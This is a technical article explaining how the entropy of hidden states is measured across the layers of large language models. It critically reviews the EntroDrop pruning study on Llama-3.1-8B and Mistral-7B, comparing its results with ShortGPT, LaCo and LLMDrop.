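# Entropy of Hidden States Across the Layers of Large Language Models

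## Hidden states and the ways of measuring their entropy

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. They process the text in a few dozen successive steps, called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every piece of the text. The entropy of the hidden states summarizes how varied these numbers are at one layer. Computing it at every layer gives a curve over the depth of the model. Researchers have used such curves to choose layers to delete, to find the layers whose hidden states make the best text features, and to explain in general terms how the network processes text.

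Published curves of entropy across layers differ in shape. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models*, reported that entropy falls over about the first three layers and then rises until the last layer in two openly available models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found that entropy dips in the middle layers of Pythia, a family of open models. The two groups calculate entropy differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

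### From tokens to a table of activations

Llama, Mistral and Pythia are decoder-only transformers, the most common design for language models. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, $d$ is 4,096. Their 32 layers then update the vector at each token position without changing its length.

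Each layer consists of an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block moves information between positions. It rescales the incoming vectors to a standard size and multiplies them by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for every position. With these stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the block computes

$$Y = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

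The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for every pair of positions, and dividing by the square root of the key length $d_k$ keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each position then receives a weighted average of the value vectors. A mask sets the weights on later positions to zero, so the average for each token includes only that token and earlier ones. Models run many of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

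The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately. It rescales the vector again, multiplies it by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Neither block replaces the vector it received. The model adds the block's output to it. For attention, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Growing Transformer*, write the step as

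$$H_{\text{post}} = H + \sum_i \mathrm{Attn}^{(i)}(H)$$

where $H$ holds the vectors before the block and the sum runs over the heads. The MLP block then adds its own output to $H_{\text{post}}$. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, a view of the transformer that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. One consequence of the addition is that a very large vector from an early block stays in the stream until some later block cancels it.

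After the last layer, a decoder matrix converts each position's vector into one score per vocabulary item, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

A hidden state is the residual stream's vector for one token after a given layer. Each attention or MLP block adds its output to the stream, and one can measure entropy either on the stream after this addition or on the block's output before it. The equations of Yang and colleagues stop at the block's output, $Y$, and leave out the addition, so it is hard to tell from the paper alone which of the two they measured at these blocks.

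Stacking the hidden states of $T$ tokens as rows gives a table with $d$ columns. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) writes this table as $X^{(\ell)} \in \mathbb{R}^{T \times d}$ for layer $\ell$. A prompt of 1,000 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B fills about 4.1 million cells per layer. A histogram usually treats these cells as separate numbers, while a nearest-neighbour estimator normally treats the table as 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions. Matrix entropy is computed from the whole table and measures how many directions its rows spread over.

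### Shannon entropy and differential entropy

Claude Shannon's entropy of 1948 applies to a variable with separate outcomes, each with a probability $p_i$:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The term $-\ln p_i$ is large for improbable outcomes, and $H$ is its average. $H$ is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all $n$ outcomes are equally likely. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit, about 0.69 nats, for logarithms to base 2. Dividing $H$ by $\ln n$ gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1.

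Activations are real numbers, and a real-valued variable has a probability density $f$ in place of a list of probabilities. Differential entropy puts the density into an integral of the same form:

$$h = -\int f(x)\,\ln f(x)\,dx$$

Differential entropy resembles discrete entropy, but it can be negative and it depends on the units of $x$. A variable spread evenly over an interval of width $w$ has a differential entropy of $\ln w$, which is 0.69 nats for a width of 2, zero for a width of 1 and −0.69 nats for a width of one half.

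The two definitions are related. Cutting the line into narrow bins of width $\Delta$ gives a Shannon entropy of about $h - \ln\Delta$, so halving the bin width adds 0.69 nats even though the data haven't changed.

### Histogram estimates

Devroye and Györfi (2021), in *On the consistency of the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimate*, call partitioning the most obvious way to estimate differential entropy. One divides the range of the values into $m$ bins, counts how many of the $N$ values fall into each, and puts the shares into Shannon's formula:

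$$\hat{H}_{\text{hist}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{n_j}{N}\,\ln\frac{n_j}{N}$$

Here $n_j$ is the count in bin $j$. Eight activations that fall into four bins as 4, 2, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 1.21 nats, and the maximum for four bins is $\ln 4 = 1.39$. Adding $\ln\Delta$ would give an estimate of differential entropy. Without that term, the result is the entropy of the binned values, and its maximum depends only on the number of bins. Yang and colleagues tried 20, 40, 80 and 160 bins, which have maximums of 3.00, 3.69, 4.38 and 5.08 nats. The height of an entropy curve is therefore hard to interpret by itself, and only layers binned in the same way are comparable. The analyst also has to choose between one range for all layers and a separate range for each, since a few extreme activations can stretch the range.

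Binning whole hidden states is hopeless. Twenty bins on each of 4,096 axes make $20^{4096}$ cells, nearly every token would have a cell to itself, and the estimate would come out close to $\ln T$ at every layer. Pooling single activation values avoids this, and the one-line description by Yang and colleagues, of activation values sorted into bins, fits that reading. It is still a reading. The 2025 version of their paper has a heading "Entropy Estimation" with no text under it and gives no formula for any estimator. (Yang and colleagues presented the study at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.)

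Pooling discards each value's position in the table. Randomly shuffling all 4.1 million cells would destroy every hidden state but leave the histogram unchanged.

### Nearest-neighbour estimates

A second way to estimate differential entropy uses the distances between data points. Density is high where points lie close together, so the distance from a point to its neighbours can be used to estimate the density there. *Estimation of Shannon differential entropy* (2024), a review of the field, credits the first estimator of this kind to Kozachenko and Leonenko in 1987.

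The procedure starts by finding, for each of $N$ samples, the distance $\varepsilon_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A ball of that radius around sample $i$ has the volume $c_d\,\varepsilon_i^d$, where $c_d$ is the volume of the ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions (for ordinary Euclidean distance, $\pi^{d/2}/\Gamma(1+d/2)$). The ball contains about $k$ of the $N$ samples and hence, as *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) puts it, a probability of roughly $k/N$. Now comes the main assumption, that the density is constant inside the ball. It follows that

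$$\hat{f}(x_i) \approx \frac{k}{N\,c_d\,\varepsilon_i^{d}}$$

Averaging $-\ln \hat{f}(x_i)$ over all samples gives a first, naive estimate. Kozachenko and Leonenko's version, in the form that *A non-parametric k-nearest neighbour entropy estimator* (2015) prints, differs from it in two terms:

$$\hat{h}_{\text{KL}} = \psi(N) - \psi(k) + \ln c_d + \frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln \varepsilon_i$$

The estimator uses the digamma function $\psi$ where the naive estimate uses a logarithm. The two functions are nearly equal for large arguments but differ for small ones. For example, $\psi(1)$ is −0.58, while $\ln 1$ is 0. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper that uses the estimator, explains that the substitution corrects the naive form's bias when $k$ or $N$ is small. Yang and colleagues tried $k$ of 25, 50, 75 and 100. Even at $k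 = 25$ the correction is only about 0.02 nats, so it makes little difference for their purposes.

The constant-density assumption matters much more. A thousand hidden states span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, and a ball that reaches from one token to its 25th neighbour covers an enormous region where the data provide no evidence about the density. Devroye and Györfi proved that for bounded data the estimate converges to the true value with probability 1 as the sample grows. This result does not bound the error for a thousand tokens in four thousand dimensions, though it is reassuring for a million samples in three dimensions. If the hidden states lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the density $f$ does not exist in the full space and the estimate has no finite value to converge to. The 2024 review describes a variant by Nilsson and Kleijn (2004) for such data.

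The formula also multiplies the average log-distance by $d$, which makes the result very sensitive to the overall magnitude of the vectors. Applying the estimator to single activations, with $d = 1$, avoids the high dimension, but then the estimate, like a histogram, does not depend on how the values are arranged in the table. Yang and colleagues write only that they estimate local density from nearest neighbours, so they may have used either whole vectors or single activations.

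### Rényi entropy

Alfréd Rényi generalised Shannon's formula in 1961 by adding a parameter, the order $\alpha$:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\ln \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 0,\ \alpha \neq 1$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1 the expression turns into Shannon entropy. The order controls how much the small probabilities count. Two sets of four shares show the effect, one with 0.25 in each place and one with 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 (values in nats):

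| Order $\alpha$ | Equal shares | Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| approaching 1 (Shannon) | 1.39 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.06 |
| approaching infinity | 1.39 | 0.03 |

The order makes no difference when the shares are equal. For the skewed set, a low order gives the three small shares nearly full weight, while a high order leaves only the largest one. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern. An appendix to *Layer by Layer* says the reverse, that small values contribute more at larger $\alpha$, but the table shows that this is a slip.

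Rényi entropy is calculated from a probability distribution, which must be obtained separately. Yang and colleagues list "Renyi Entropy" as their third estimation method but do not state its order or the distribution they used, so their results under that name are difficult to interpret.

### Matrix entropy and effective rank

Most of the layer-by-layer studies avoid densities because, as *Robust and Fast Measure of Information via Low-rank Representation* (2022) points out, Rényi entropy depends on the distribution of the underlying variable, which is an obstacle for high-dimensional data. In 2014, Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe proposed a substitute that needs only a matrix of similarities between the samples.

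For hidden states the calculation begins with the table $X$. One multiplies it by its own transpose to get the Gram matrix $K = XX^{\top}$, whose entries are the inner products between pairs of tokens. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ equal the squared singular values $\sigma_i^2$ of $X$, and each is the sum of the squared lengths of all tokens along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing by their total, which is also the sum of the squares of all activations in the table, gives shares that add up to 1:

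$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\mathrm{tr}(K)} = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

These shares go into Rényi's formula in place of probabilities. Nearly all the studies use the limit $\alpha \to 1$, where

$$S_1(X) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use this form, as do Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, a study from Qualcomm. The original proposal allows many measures of similarity. Skean and colleagues chose the plain inner product because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models encode concepts such as truth or part of speech along directions in activation space.

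The shares behave like probabilities in the arithmetic, but they are not the probabilities of any random outcome. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls the measure a surrogate for Rényi entropy.

For example, if four tokens have mutually perpendicular hidden states of equal length, the shares are 0.25 each and the matrix entropy is $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats, the maximum for four rows. Lengthening one of the vectors by a factor of about 9.8 makes its squared length 97 times that of each of the others. The shares become 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the entropy drops to about 0.17 nats.

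In a different table, where all four vectors have equal length and are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.96 between every pair, the shares are again exactly 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Low matrix entropy therefore has at least two possible causes, one token with a very long vector or many tokens with vectors in similar directions, and the entropy alone does not distinguish them.

The exponential of the entropy, called the effective rank, is easier to picture because it can be read as the number of directions in use. It is 4 for the equal shares and about 1.2 for the skewed ones. Papers differ in which spectrum they use. The original definition, by Roy and Vetterli in 2007, uses shares of the unsquared singular values, which gives about 2.2 for the skewed example. *Layer by Layer* states as a theorem that this version of the effective rank never exceeds the exponential of the matrix entropy,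 but in the example 2.2 exceeds 1.2. The inequality runs the other way because squaring widens the gap between large and small singular values. The proof rescales the singular values and the eigenvalues so that each list sums to 1, but still treats one list as the square of the other. The error does not affect the measured curves, which are computed directly from the formula for $S_1$.

Skean and colleagues interpret each eigenvalue as the variance of the samples along one direction. This is correct if the average hidden state is first subtracted from every row, but the formula as printed omits this step. Without it, a component that all tokens share will count as a dominant direction even if the tokens vary freely around it.

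Studies also differ in what they use as rows. Prompt entropy, the measure in most published curves, uses one row per token of a single prompt. Its maximum is the logarithm of $T$ or $d$, whichever is smaller, so a 1,000-token prompt can reach 6.9 nats but a 100-token prompt only 4.6. Comparing prompts of different lengths therefore requires the normalised form. Dataset entropy uses one row per prompt, the average of its hidden states, and measures how far apart whole prompts lie. Goel and colleagues first average hidden states across blocks and samples into a table of 32 rows.

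Matrix entropy and histogram entropy can rank two layers in opposite orders. Suppose that at one layer all 1,000 tokens have the same hidden state, and that its 4,096 values follow a broad bell curve. A histogram of those values has high entropy, but the matrix entropy is zero because every row points the same way. The nearest-neighbour estimate has no finite value because every distance is zero. At another layer, suppose each token has a single activation of 1 in a column of its own and zeros everywhere else. Matrix entropy is at its maximum of 6.9 nats, while histogram entropy is only about 0.002 nats because all but one in 4,096 values are zero. Real layers are nowhere near either extreme, but a rise in one measure still does not guarantee a rise in the other.

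### Entropies of predictions and of attention

Two further quantities appear in the literature as entropy by layer, and neither is an entropy of hidden states.

Ali and colleagues measure the entropy of predictions with a method called Entropy-Lens. It takes a token's hidden state after a given layer and applies the decoder matrix and softmax that the model normally applies only after the last layer. This shortcut, known as the logit lens, gives a probability for every item in the vocabulary, and Entropy-Lens computes the Shannon entropy of those probabilities. Each token therefore has one entropy value per layer, with a maximum of about 11.8 nats for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 items. This value roughly tracks the number of candidates for the next token. To check this, Ali and colleagues defined the candidates as the smallest set of tokens that together hold 60% of the probability. They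 compared layer-to-layer changes in the size of this set with changes in entropy and found rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 across four Llama and Gemma models.

Each model family also has a characteristic prediction-entropy curve. In GPT models, entropy starts high and falls gradually across the layers. In Llama models, it starts low, climbs to a long plateau, and falls at the end. This climb need not accompany the rise that Yang and colleagues describe, because matrix entropy can be high while prediction entropy is close to zero. That happens when every hidden state at a layer points in its own direction and each decodes to a single token with probability near 1. Prediction entropy is also harder to interpret in the early layers. Training fits the decoder matrix to the last layer's output, so a flat distribution near the start may partly reflect a poor match. Goel and colleagues use both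 quantities in separate steps: they rank tokens by the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, keep the top 30%, and compute matrix entropy from the hidden states of those tokens.

Attention entropy concerns the weights inside the attention block. Each row of weights adds up to 1, so Shannon's formula applies to it directly. Chen and colleagues take the weights that the last of $N$ tokens places on all the tokens and divide by the largest possible value:

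$$\mathcal{E} = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{N,j}\ln A_{N,j}$$

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues average the entropy over all rows of the attention matrix and call the result a mixing score. A head that places 97% of its weight on the first token and 1% on each of three others has an attention entropy of 0.17 nats, or 0.12 after normalisation. The arithmetic is the same as in the matrix example, but this entropy measures how the head spreads its weight across tokens, not the properties of the vectors at those tokens. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, Chen and colleagues found that low-entropy heads mostly concentrated their weight this way on a token with little meaning, known as an attention sink. High-entropy heads spread their weight over selected tokens across the whole context, and disabling them reduced the model's performance most.

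## The study of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B that reported a fall and then a rise

In an April 2025 preprint, Yang and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research reported that entropy falls over the first few layers and rises over the rest. They were looking for a better rule for pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained model so that it needs less memory and runs faster. Existing rules deleted the blocks that changed the direction of the hidden states least. The team argued that direction is a poor guide to how much a block contributes, and tried entropy instead.

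### The entropy curve

Yang and colleagues ran web pages (C4), Wikipedia articles (Wikitext2), legal text and medical text through Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They estimated the entropy of the hidden states at every depth, both for whole transformer layers and separately for the attention and MLP blocks inside them.

According to the study, entropy in all of these curves falls from layer 1 to layer 3 and then rises gradually until layer 32. The turning point comes after less than a tenth of the depth, much earlier than the dip that Skean and colleagues found in the middle layers of Pythia. The fall is also based on much less data than the rise. It covers two steps from one layer to the next, or three counting the step from the embedding table to layer 1, while the rise covers 29.

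The authors suggest that in the early layers the model "compresses information, filters redundant features, and forms compact representations", and that in the later layers it enriches the hidden states and adds context. To support the first claim, they cite earlier pruning studies in which deleting the first layers did great damage. Those results show that the first layers matter, but those layers could matter for reasons other than compression. The study doesn't test compression directly, for example by trying to recover the input text from the hidden states at each layer. A wider spread of activation values also doesn't necessarily carry more information about the text.

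The authors also infer from the gradual rise in entropy that each of the later layers seems to contribute similarly to transforming the hidden states. But a heatmap later in the paper shows that the increase at each layer shrinks with depth in both models, and from this they conclude that the deepest layers add less than the others and are more redundant. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile. If all the later layers contributed about equally, the ranking by entropy increase that the pruning method depends on would mostly reflect noise. The heatmap is the more detailed evidence, so the curve is better described as a rise that flattens towards the end.

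### Changing the text and the estimator settings

The heatmaps look much the same for all four text sets. To test whether the remaining differences matter in practice, Yang and colleagues used each set in turn as the calibration dataset, from which the method estimates entropy, and used the estimates to choose 12 attention blocks to remove. Average accuracy hardly changed from one set to another. This is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on the subject of the text. However, all four sets are ordinary prose, and the study has no curves for shuffled words or for an untrained network, which would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture alone.

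The team also varied the number of bins from 20 to 160 and the neighbour count from 25 to 100. The ranking of the layers stayed largely the same within each estimator.

This result is reassuring but was to be expected. Each doubling of the number of bins adds the same 0.69 nats at every layer, as long as the values have a smooth distribution. EntroDrop, the pruning method, uses only the difference between one layer and the next, so the added amount cancels:

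$$(H_l + \ln 2) - (H_{l-1} + \ln 2) = H_l - H_{l-1}$$

Going from 20 to 160 bins therefore raises the whole curve by about 2.08 nats without changing its shape. Changing the neighbour count also has little effect on differences between layers where the density is locally even. The test rules out the possibility that the curve's shape comes from one particular bin count, but it can't detect an error that all the bin counts share, such as a range stretched by a few extreme activations.

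The two estimators give very different absolute values, as their definitions would suggest. Comparing how they rank the layers would be more useful, but the study provides only indirect evidence for this comparison. Models pruned with either estimator keep high accuracy after 12 attention blocks are removed.

Models pruned using a third estimator, Rényi entropy, lost noticeably more accuracy on both Llama and Mistral. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects, the pruned Mistral model did poorly from the first removals. The team suggests that Rényi entropy is too sensitive to certain probability distributions. This is hard to check without knowing which order of Rényi entropy they used. But an order close to 1, applied to the same bins, would have ranked the layers almost exactly as the histogram did, so they must have used a very different order or a different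 underlying distribution.

### Details missing from the description

The preprint doesn't specify the bin range, how the team pooled values, or how it treated the BOS token, the marker that the model receives before the text. The treatment of the BOS token may matter most, because in many models the first token has a few activations far larger than any others. If they are included, the bins have to cover a much wider range, and most ordinary values may fall into a few bins near zero. The preprint also doesn't report how much text was used for each curve and gives no error bars.

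According to a summary of the 2026 conference version on the website Paper Notes, Yang and colleagues divide the activations into discrete values and apply Shannon's formula to the resulting shares. This supports but does not confirm the idea that the histogram pools all activation values at a layer. The summary has no details on the bin range or the BOS token, but others can check these choices in the team's released code, EntroDrop.

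### How EntroDrop chooses what to remove

EntroDrop removes the blocks that raise entropy least, but only after the turning point. It needs no retraining and works in four steps.

1. Run the calibration dataset through the complete model and collect the hidden states $Z^l$ after every block $l$.
2. Estimate the entropy $H(Z^l)$ at each block and find the block $S_{\text{start}}$ where the rise begins. Exempt everything before it from pruning.
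3. For each remaining block, compute the entropy increase

$$\Delta H^l = H(Z^l) - H(Z^{l-1})$$

4. Sort these blocks by $\Delta H^l$ and delete the $K$ blocks with the smallest values.

The user chooses $K$, and the blocks can be whole layers or attention blocks alone. The residual stream makes deletion possible because the layer after a deleted one can take the hidden states that the deleted layer would have received.

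An invented model with eight layers shows the arithmetic (values in nats):

| Layer | Entropy after the layer | Increase | Decision for $K = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | – | exempt |
| 2 | 2.30 | −0.30 | exempt |
| 3 | 2.10 | −0.20 | exempt |
| 4 | 2.40 | 0.30 | keep |
| 5 | 2.62 | 0.22 | keep |
| 6 | 2.70 | 0.08 | remove |
| 7 | 2.85 | 0.15 | keep |
| 8 | 2.88 | 0.03 | remove |

Without the exemption, the method would delete layers 2 and 3 first, because their entropy increases are negative and therefore the smallest. Yet earlier work had found the first layers to be among the most important. With the exemption, the method treats a small entropy increase in the later layers as a sign of redundancy, but a decrease in the early layers as a sign of importance. The paper's justification is its two-stage interpretation, but the same exemption would follow from the earlier pruning results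 without any theory of compression.

Yang and colleagues count layer 3 in both stages, and their formula allows the block at $S_{\text{start}}$ to be removed. In the example, setting $S_{\text{start}}$ to 3 would make layer 3 the first layer removed, so the search has to begin at layer 4. They state that the calibration dataset determines the boundary between the stages but do not give a procedure for finding it.

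EntroDrop also estimates all the entropy increases only once, on the intact model. Removing a layer changes the input to every later layer, which could change their entropy increases, but the method does not recompute them.

### The methods it competes with

The team compared EntroDrop with two methods that shorten the model by whole layers and one that removes only attention blocks.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced a score called Block Influence. It is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a token's hidden state before a layer and after it:

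$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_l \cdot x_{l+1}}{\|x_l\|\,\|x_{l+1}\|}\right]$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so a layer that barely changes the direction of the hidden states has a score near zero. ShortGPT deletes the layers with the lowest scores. When Men and colleagues removed 10 of the 40 layers in Llama-2-13B this way, its MMLU result fell only from 55.0 to 52.2.

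The second method, from *LaCo* (2024), merges layers near the end of the network into earlier ones. Users cannot directly set how many layers it removes, so to compare it with other methods at exactly 4 or 8 removed layers, they have to adjust its settings until it removes that many.

The third is LLMDrop, from *What Matters in Transformers?* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024). It applies the cosine score to attention blocks and MLP blocks separately, and includes the residual stream on both sides of the comparison. The paper found that removing MLP blocks hurt performance much more than removing attention blocks. In Mistral-7B, removing eight attention blocks lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 70.3 to 69.8, removing eight MLP blocks lowered it to 53.4, and removing eight whole layers lowered it to 58.6.

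Cosine similarity and entropy can, in principle, give completely different results. If a layer doubled the length of every hidden state, no direction would change and Block Influence would be zero, but the differential entropy would rise by 0.69 nats per dimension. If a layer instead shuffled the 4,096 activations of every hidden state in the same way, the directions would change drastically, but a histogram of the pooled values would stay the same. EntroDrop would then rate the layer as useless, even though every later layer depends on the position of each activation. The pruning results give some evidence on whether real layers come close to either case.

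### Results in the preprint

Yang and colleagues tested the pruned models on eleven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, its Chinese counterpart CMMLU, and several tests of commonsense and science knowledge. They reported the following averages in the preprint.

| Model and number removed | LaCo (layers) | ShortGPT (layers) | EntroDrop (layers) | LLMDrop (attention) | EntroDrop (attention) |
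|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 0.628 | 0.628 | 0.628 | 0.628 | 0.628 |
| Llama, 4 | 0.576 | 0.577 | 0.590 | 0.628 | 0.627 |
| Llama, 8 | 0.409 | 0.382 | 0.513 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| Llama, 12 | 0.371 | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.601 | 0.601 |
| Llama, 16 | 0.340 | 0.325 | 0.320 | 0.435 | 0.478 |
| Mistral, none | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0.601 |
| Mistral, 4 | 0.341 | 0.540 | 0.543 | 0.598 | 0.599 |
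| Mistral, 8 | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.594 | 0.595 |
| Mistral, 12 | 0.344 | 0.340 | 0.378 | 0.548 | 0.576 |
| Mistral, 16 | 0.329 | 0.325 | 0.317 | 0.445 | 0.495 |

Random guessing would score about 0.31 on these eleven benchmarks, given the number of answer options in each. With 16 layers removed, all three layer-pruning methods score close to that, so the differences between them mean very little.

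The table supports a weaker claim than the authors' conclusion that their method, EntroDrop, consistently gives the best results. Against ShortGPT, EntroDrop is ahead in four of the eight comparisons, level in two and slightly behind in two. Against LLMDrop, it is ahead in five, level in one and behind in two, but the gap is never larger than about 0.001 with 4 or 8 attention blocks removed. EntroDrop is clearly ahead of ShortGPT on Llama with 8 layers removed and, by a smaller margin, on Mistral with 12 removed. It is clearly ahead of LLMDrop on Mistral with 12 blocks removed and on both models with 16 removed.

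Removing attention blocks also makes the models faster. In a test with 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 of output, running time fell linearly with the number of blocks removed, and accuracy dropped little until about 12 were removed. Removing 12 blocks from Llama, 37.5% of its attention blocks, lowered its average score by about 4%.

#### The gap at eight layers on Llama

The largest difference in the table is the 13 points between EntroDrop and ShortGPT on Llama with 8 layers removed. EntroDrop does better on all eleven benchmarks there, so the gap doesn't come from one unusual test. With 12 layers removed, the two methods have identical scores on every benchmark to four decimal places. Unless the table repeats a row by mistake, both methods must have removed the same 12 layers.

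Each method ranks the layers once and removes them from the bottom of the ranking, so the first eight it removes are always among the first 12. EntroDrop and ShortGPT therefore ranked the same 12 of Llama's 32 layers as the most dispensable, and differed only in the order within that group. Any two sets of eight layers drawn from the same 12 share at least four, so the 13-point difference with eight layers removed comes from at most four exchanged layers.

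The effects of removing layers can be erratic. ShortGPT's average score on Llama rises from 0.382 to 0.397 when it removes four more layers, and its score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rises from 0.405 to 0.516. The first eight layers on its list may be a bad combination. Tests on more models would show whether choosing layers by entropy reliably avoids such combinations or did so here by chance. On Mistral, the two methods chose the same eight layers, and when they removed four, their scores differed by only 0.003.

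#### The gap at twelve attention blocks on Mistral

On Mistral with 12 attention blocks removed, EntroDrop averages 0.576 and LLMDrop 0.548. Nearly half of this difference comes from CommonsenseQA, where EntroDrop scores 0.545 and LLMDrop 0.405. EntroDrop also leads on nine of the other ten benchmarks, mostly by 0.01 to 0.05.

EntroDrop's lead also depends on how well the baseline, LLMDrop, performed. Six of the eleven benchmarks appear in the 2024 study by He and colleagues, which introduced LLMDrop. On those six, their pruned Mistral model kept 96.1% of its original total score after losing 12 attention blocks. In the Salesforce tests, LLMDrop kept 93.9% and EntroDrop kept 96.6%. The two studies may differ in model version, calibration text and prompting, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, if LLMDrop had matched its 2024 result in the Salesforce tests, EntroDrop's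 lead on the shared benchmarks would have been about four fifths smaller.

### Results in the conference version

The average scores changed between the preprint and the conference version. According to Paper Notes' summary of the later table, Yang and colleagues now use 13 benchmarks, and the unpruned Llama model averages 0.587 instead of 0.628.

| Removed from Llama | ShortGPT (layers) | EntroDrop (layers) | LLMDrop (attention) | EntroDrop (attention) |
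|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.596 | 0.595 |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.458 | 0.593 | 0.591 |
| 12 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.547 | 0.547 |
| 16 | 0.296 | 0.298 | 0.421 | 0.460 |

The results are broadly the same. EntroDrop's advantage over ShortGPT at eight layers grows from 13 to almost 16 points, and both pairs of scores at 12 layers remain identical, which makes a copying mistake in the preprint less likely. EntroDrop is now slightly ahead of ShortGPT at 16 layers. With 12 attention blocks removed, Llama keeps 93% of its average score, a little less than the 95% that the summary gives as the main result.

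Two additional benchmarks can't account for all the changes. ShortGPT's eleven scores at eight layers total 4.21 in the preprint, but an average of 0.302 over 13 benchmarks gives a total of only 3.92. If the summary's numbers are right, some benchmarks must have been replaced or scored differently.

### What successful pruning says about the two stages

The results show that entropy increase is a usable guide to which later blocks a model can do without. It works about as well as cosine similarity in most comparisons and better in a few. The paper presents this as support for its account of information flow, but the support is weak for the first stage and only somewhat stronger for the second.

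EntroDrop never removes anything from the first stage, so its success doesn't test whether the early layers compress information. For the second stage, the results support the claim that blocks with small entropy increases are dispensable, but they don't show that blocks with large increases add information. One way to test that would be to remove the later blocks with the largest increases and see whether this does more damage than removing equally deep blocks with small increases. The study does not include this comparison.

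There is also a simpler explanation for why the method works. Men and colleagues derive it in an appendix to *ShortGPT*, starting from the fact that these models rescale the hidden states before each block. The rescaling keeps the size of each block's output roughly constant, while the residual stream to which the block adds it keeps growing. At random initialisation, the length of the stream grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of layers $L$. If each new output is perpendicular to the stream, the cosine between input and output is

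$$\cos(x_L, x_{L+1}) \approx \sqrt{\frac{L}{L+1}}$$

The similarity is 0.87 for $L = 3$ and 0.98 for $L = 30$, so deep layers change the stream by a small fraction of its size. The derivation covers only untrained models, but Men and colleagues found the same high similarity in the deep layers of the trained models they examined.

A block that barely changes the hidden states will usually barely change their entropy. Small updates could therefore explain why the entropy increases shrink with depth, why EntroDrop and ShortGPT sometimes pick the same layers, and why the models still work without those layers. This explanation does not assume that the rise in entropy is a gain in information.

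Depth alone might explain part of EntroDrop's performance. If the entropy increases shrank steadily from layer to layer, EntroDrop would remove the last $K$ layers. Men and colleagues tried this order on Llama-2. It did well on MMLU but poorly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The Salesforce comparison has no such baseline, so the contribution of entropy beyond depth is unknown. One reason to expect poor results from removing layers by depth alone is that it deletes the final layer. Deleting that layer from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, almost entirely because of its MLP block. Removing only its attention block raised perplexity to 7.65.

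Other research also casts doubt on information flow as the reason attention blocks can be removed. In *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that attention blocks are already redundant in randomly initialised models, which have not learned to compress or expand anything. They trace the redundancy to sparse attention patterns, overly similar token vectors and small attention outputs. This is strong evidence that much of the redundancy comes from the architecture.

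Methods that don't use entropy can also find dispensable blocks. *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs* describes a method that uses only the model's weights. It measures how strongly the query and key matrices of each attention block are coupled and removes the blocks with the weakest coupling. The paper suggests that some deep attention blocks learn during training to mute their own output. This explanation fits poorly with redundancy in untrained models, unless training adds to an effect that is already there. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) examines another signal, the share of a head's attention that goes to the BOS token. Heads that give this token most of their weight are concentrated in the deeper layers, and removing them leaves accuracy close to its original level, while removing other heads has more variable effects.

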